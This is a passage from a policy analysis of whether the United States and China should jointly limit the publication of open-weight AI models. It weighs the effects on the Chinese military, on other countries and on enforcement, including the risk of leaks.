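If the United States and China agreed to keep their strongest general models closed, developers could not download one country's best new models as a substitute for the other's. An American company that wanted a base model like Kimi would have to buy access to a closed model or pretrain its own. Russian companies, Iran, North Korea and criminal groups can't easily do either. They could keep using older releases, but they would fall further behind each month.

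The PLA would lose much less. Zhipu or Alibaba could install a closed model on a military network, and the government could require them to. Amodei thinks the most dangerous model may be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to the PLA, and a limit on publication would not prevent that. Such a limit might slow the spread of AI through the lower levels of the PLA, since a hospital or research institute would need a supplier's cooperation and perhaps a budget before it could try a new model. Chinese laboratories could also no longer study and build on each other's weights, which could slow them all a little.

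China would give up more than the United States under a limit on open models. The United States has few open models near the frontier, so its government would lose little by accepting a limit, though Meta and Amazon would object. China would lose one of its best ways to win foreign users. Luong counts more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face. Beijing would probably want something in return, and the obvious request would be easier access to chips, which would help the PLA far more than the limit would hurt it.

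Beijing may choose to close some models for its own reasons. Officials have discussed options from registering basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China, but had made no decision as of July, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. If China closed its models alone, its own military would keep the benefit and everyone else would lose access. A joint limit would be more useful to Washington if it covered testing as well as publication. Amodei argues that safety tests would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because this would protect China too.

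Compliance would be fairly easy to check, because a company can't publish weights in secret. Leaks and releases from other countries would be harder to prevent. One stolen copy of a strong model would undo much of the limit, as the LLaMA leak undid much of Meta's limit on access to that model. Developers in France or the United Arab Emirates could keep publishing unless they joined the agreement, and NTIA counts France, South Korea and Taiwan among the economies that actively support open models. Their releases might be weaker than Kimi, but rival programs could still build on them, as ChatBIT was built on a weak model.
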